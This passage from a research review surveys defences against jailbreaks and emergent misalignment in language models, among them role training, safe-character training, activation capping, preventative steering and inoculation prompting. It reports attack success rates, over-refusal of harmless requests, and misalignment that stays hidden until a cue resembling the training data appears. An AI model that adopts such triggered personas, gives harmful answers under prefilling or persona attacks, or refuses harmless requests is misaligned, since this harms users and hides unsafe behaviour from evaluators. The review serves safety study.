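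The choice of examples mattered much more for jailbreaks. Llama refused 46.1% of them after ordinary role training, 46.4% with the random set and 62.5% with SaRFT. But two general-purpose selection methods, which don't take the role into account, reached 58.4% and 59.1%. Some training examples evidently do more damage than others, though it seems possible to find most of the damaging ones without knowing which character they portray.

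Zhao and colleagues also read some of the answers SaRFT selected. The selected answers for Stephen Hawking showed fewer signs of his character than the unselected ones, and the researchers conclude that playing such a character well supports safety. This pattern follows partly from the selection rule, because an answer that the role description makes very likely has a high role score and is harder to select.

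The ROSE method changes how the model chooses words as it answers, without altering the role-trained weights. It raised Llama's refusals to 94.5%, almost the original level, but kept only about 42% of the gain in role-play quality. Role training had evidently not destroyed the model's ability to refuse, which fits Guo and colleagues' idea of a broken route to refusal. The loss of role-play quality suggests that staying in character and refusing compete to some extent. None of these tests includes harmless requests, so whether ROSE or SaRFT causes over-refusal remains unknown.

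Developers can also add safety examples to the training data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which ones help most, using 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples with no character in them. They compared refusals and safe answers to both harmful and harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests protected the model best, so their "behaviour-aware" sampling uses only those and spreads them evenly across types of harm.

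On a harm scale from 0 to 4, the model scored 2.37 without safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones and 1.19 with 150 chosen this way. With 1,000 examples, how they were chosen hardly mattered (0.57 against 0.53). Adding too many safety examples made the model reject harmless requests.

This further supports the erosion account, since neither the damage nor the repair required a character. However, the paper names the model as LLaMA 2 7B, not the chat version. If that model had no safety training, the added examples taught it to refuse rather than preserving safety behaviour it already had.

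### Training the model to be someone safe

The character account suggests a different remedy, training the model on a character who wouldn't help with harm. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues did this with a fictional person who is kind, honest and competent at most tasks. They took 609 questions from two personality questionnaires and a survey of social values, and had a large model answer them in the character's voice. The large model also rewrote the questions as everyday situations, such as an invitation to a neighbour's gathering, and responded to those in character. The researchers added 240 in-character refusals of jailbreaks and harmful requests. The character's description never appears in the training data, so the trained model has to learn the character from the answers.

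Their control dataset was the same length and contained the same 240 harmful prompts, along with plain refusals and ordinary chat. They also tested each model with a prefilling attack, which forces the answer to begin with eager agreement. In each cell below, the first figure is for the control and the second is for the safe character. The first three models had no earlier chat training.

| Model | Attack success | Attack success with prefilling | Harmless requests fully answered |
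|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.3% / 8.7% | 42.6% / 16.5% | 30.0% / 54.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.7% / 1.8% | 65.1% / 23.3% | 24.4% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1% / 14.4% | 41.3% / 19.6% | 24.0% / 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.6% / 21.9% | 17.2% / 28.6% | 26.4% / 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.9% / 3.5% | 6.7% / 1.9% | 56.8% / 66.4% |

The largest gains are under prefilling, where a model that has learned only to open with a refusal should fail, so the character data apparently gave the first three models some protection beyond the first few tokens. The safe character also reduced over-refusal, although even Llama failed to fully answer almost half of the harmless requests.

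The evidence for the method is much weaker for models that already had safety training. It made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more vulnerable to prefilling than it was before any of this training (22.5%), and Qwen3-4B-Instruct resisted prefilling almost as well without the method (2.0%).

The control doesn't isolate the effect of the character either. The character dataset has about three times as many examples as the control. Its examples are also shorter and nearly all about values or social situations, while the control contains general chat. Training a model to play a rude or indifferent character on the same questions would show whether the kindness matters.

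Pang and colleagues also put the character's description in the system prompt of a model called LRC-4B. The attack success rate fell from 37.2% to 33.0%, a modest improvement like those from the safety-monitor prompts. Ordinary safety training without the character lowered the rate to 22.2%, and training on the character lowered it to 18.8%. The character itself therefore reduced the rate by about three points in training and four as a prompt.

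*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* tests the character account more directly, because its training examples include no harmful requests. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people". Each round of training had two parts:

1. Search for a small change to the model's activations that pushes it toward agreeing with the statement.
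2. Update the weights so that the model disagrees in spite of that change.

After 30 rounds, which took minutes on one graphics processor, the attack success rate was close to zero for plain harmful requests and for five kinds of jailbreak. Scores for knowledge, arithmetic and factual accuracy barely changed. On 1,000 harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous, refusals rose from 53% to 66%. A model given the same kind of adversarial training on 4,947 harmful prompts refused 99% of those harmless requests, so the personality training did not work simply by making the model refuse everything.

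The researchers then replaced the statements with ones about traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. In other versions they shuffled the answers, or inverted them so that the model was trained to agree that it insults people. All three versions could also reduce attack success, but with a severe loss of general ability. If good traits were the only source of the protection, inverting them should have made the model less safe.

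Adversarial training of this kind can probably make a model harder to attack by damaging it, whatever the statements contain. The character account therefore depends on how much capability each version loses for the same resistance to attack. When the researchers compared versions at an attack success rate of about 5%, the model trained to reject bad traits scored at least 19% higher on a short knowledge test than any other version. This is moderate evidence that good character and refusal share something inside the model.

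The method also partly worked on Mistral-7B, which had much weaker safety training. Its attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell from 79% to 33% after eight rounds, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the model already having strong refusals.

### Keeping activations near the Assistant

Activation capping acts while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the activation's component along the Assistant axis, the direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters. With h as the activation and v as the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

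h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v is (1,0) and τ is 4. An activation of (3,4) is one unit below the minimum along v, so it becomes (4,4). An activation of (6,2) is already above the minimum, so it is unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would have moved both.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded for the Assistant and other characters, which is about the Assistant's own average. Capping eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these tests,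 so the figures probably make capping look somewhat better than it is.

The results of capping are good evidence that distance from the Assistant contributes to the harm. Capping probably doesn't work by adding refusal directly, since Zhong and Li found that their version of the axis pointed slightly away from refusal in two smaller models. The capped models could still role-play. When a user cast the capped Qwen as a broker of inside information, it accepted the role but steered the user toward legal alternatives or refused.

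Distance from the Assistant only partly predicts harmful answers, though. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer an innocent question in one of 275 roles and then sent it a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the Assistant character seems to make harmful answers possible, and the new character's values then affect how often they occur.

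The right threshold also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that, in Qwen3-32B, thresholds set with English conversations do not transfer to other languages. If the default Assistant sits lower on the axis in some language, an English threshold would alter its ordinary answers. If it sits higher, the model could drift some way before capping took effect.

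Steering can itself weaken safety, as it did with the kind and conscientious persona on Llama. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) suggests that part of this loss of safety is avoidable. Steering Qwen2.5-7B toward sycophancy raised its average attack success rate by about ten points. When the experimenters removed from the vector a direction learned from three other behaviours, the increase fell to 4.7 points and the model remained just as sycophantic. This supports the idea that steering vectors overlap with directions that matter for safety, and that the trait itself causes less of the damage than it appears to.

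### Supplying the bad trait during training

Two remedies for emergent misalignment work by making the model worse during training. Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed along with persona vectors, adds an "evil" vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. In an invented example, fitting the harmful training answers requires a value of 3 along the evil direction, and the model's own value is 1. Ordinary training would change the weights to make up the difference of 2. If the experimenter adds the 2 with the vector, training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the model's value returns to 1 once the vector is removed.

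Inoculation prompting, which Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested, does the same with a system prompt. The developer adds a prompt such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" during training and leaves it out when the model is in use. Because the prompt already accounts for the bad answers, training is less likely to make the model give them unprompted.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with a penalty for drifting from the original model and with mixing in 5% harmless data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table averages their results over the four datasets. A good remedy should lower the first column without lowering the second, because the aim is to stop misalignment from spreading beyond the task while still letting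 the model learn it.

| Remedy | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Misaligned on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Drift penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Random harmless data | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0% | 36.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |

In the insecure code experiment, preventative steering cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 4.0% to 0.1% but left the rate on coding questions at about 51%. In Nadaf's persona subspace study, by contrast, blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning its bad task. The insecure code result suggests that an evil direction mediates the spread of misalignment but isn't necessary for the narrow coding habit, as the shared-character explanation predicts. The pattern isn't general, because on bad legal advice preventative steering also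 cut misalignment on the training task, from 22.7% to 3.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Preventative steering can severely reduce a model's performance when used in reinforcement learning. Training a smaller Qwen model on maths problems normally raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the evil vector added at the usual strength, accuracy fell to 38.3%. A likely reason is that the model has to write its own answers during this training while the vector distorts its activations. With inoculation prompting, accuracy still rose to 91.0%.

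The drift penalty has a different weakness, in that it restrains useful changes along with harmful ones. When Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of the arithmetic symbols, a model trained with the penalty solved none of the problems at the first level of difficulty, while a model trained the ordinary way solved 30%. The penalty's success therefore gives little evidence of which change causes misalignment.

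Selected harmless data did best overall. The researchers scored each candidate example by comparing its loss (how improbable the answer is) under misaligned models and under the original:

score = (average misaligned loss − original loss) / (original loss + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. Without it, an answer with losses of 3 and 2 scores 0.5. A misaligned model would be unlikely to give a high-scoring answer. Examples chosen using models misaligned by medical, legal and security advice also protected a model trained on insecure code, which suggests that these kinds of misalignment have something in common. But random harmless data alone reduced the rate for code from 4.0% to 0.6%, so selecting the examples added only a little there.

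The researchers removed refusals from the selected data because refusals made the model's answers less coherent, and the remaining data still prevented almost all the misalignment. Pham and colleagues had found that including refusals in the data was the best way to keep a model from losing its tendency to refuse. Misalignment and the loss of refusals respond to different data, as one would expect if they have different causes.

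Repairing a model after it has become misaligned works less well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice gave it a misalignment rate of 40.7%. Steering it toward honesty lowered the rate to 20.8% at best, even though its score on an honesty test rose well above the original model's. The training had therefore changed more than the model's honesty.

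Inoculation prompting was the weakest of the five remedies on this model, though Kaczér and colleagues found it effective on the 32-billion-parameter version. The prompt may not have brought out the trait in the smaller model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts which bring out a trait more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that common inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the trait they name, possibly because the original model refuses. Of ten rewordings, the best told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". Assigning a role worked better than describing the assistant as evil, which is consistent with the character account.

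### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

A remedy can also look successful because the tests lack the cue that triggers the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three common remedies on the standard questions, then on versions that resembled the training data.

Diluting bad data with good data was the clearest case of a remedy hiding the problem. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt instructing it to write its answers as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none with that prompt.

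A second dataset, made up of recipes, shows that the cue can be a topic. The only poisonous recipes were for fish. A model trained on this dataset gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good data worked much better. After 10,000 helpful chat examples, a GPT-4o model that had been trained to write insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and about 0.1% without it. The further training removed nearly all of the misalignment, and what remained was mostly on two of the eight questions.

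Inoculation prompting left more misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling the model malicious and evil. Afterwards it behaved well with no system prompt, but some harmless prompts made it misaligned, including one that described it as a direct, honest assistant. A prompt to tell it like it is and not worry about offending people had an especially strong effect. That prompt closely resembles the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025. Tan and colleagues, in the other paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, had already found that the prompt "You write secure code" could trigger the misalignment.

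The most extreme case used the harmless facts that lead a model to take on Hitler's identity. In the original experiment, an unusual answer format triggered this identity, and 31% of answers to a question about the model's name then contained "Hitler". Dubiński and colleagues inoculated against this with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models then almost never named Hitler without a system prompt, but named him nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led them to name Hitler. The effect varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

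These results fit the idea of conditional personas better than the idea that narrow training gives a model one new character in every context. When a cue is present, the misbehaviour is as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment, which a narrow habit wouldn't explain. But the character seems to appear when the prompt superficially resembles the training data, as Li and colleagues' work on distance would suggest. If the model were reasoning about which character the prompt called for, it should not have adopted the Hitler persona when told to avoid unexpected characters.

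The hidden misalignment was weaker when the training data resembled the model's own behaviour. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, it was misaligned 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Including the reasoning behind each wrong answer in the training data may also help. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the experimenters had removed it. Such reasoning might include a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the behaviour an innocent explanation.

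Both conditions are closer to how companies train their products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a production reinforcement learning setup, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. The Anthropic researchers also found that safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests in which the model acts as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much conditional misalignment remains in a commercial model after inoculation.

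One possible improvement is to use the inoculation prompt only on training examples that contain the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) does this and gives the clean examples neutral prompts, unrelated statements or prompts that negate the inoculation. The model is therefore also trained on similar wording paired with good behaviour, and the paper reports that this narrows the range of prompts that trigger the trait.
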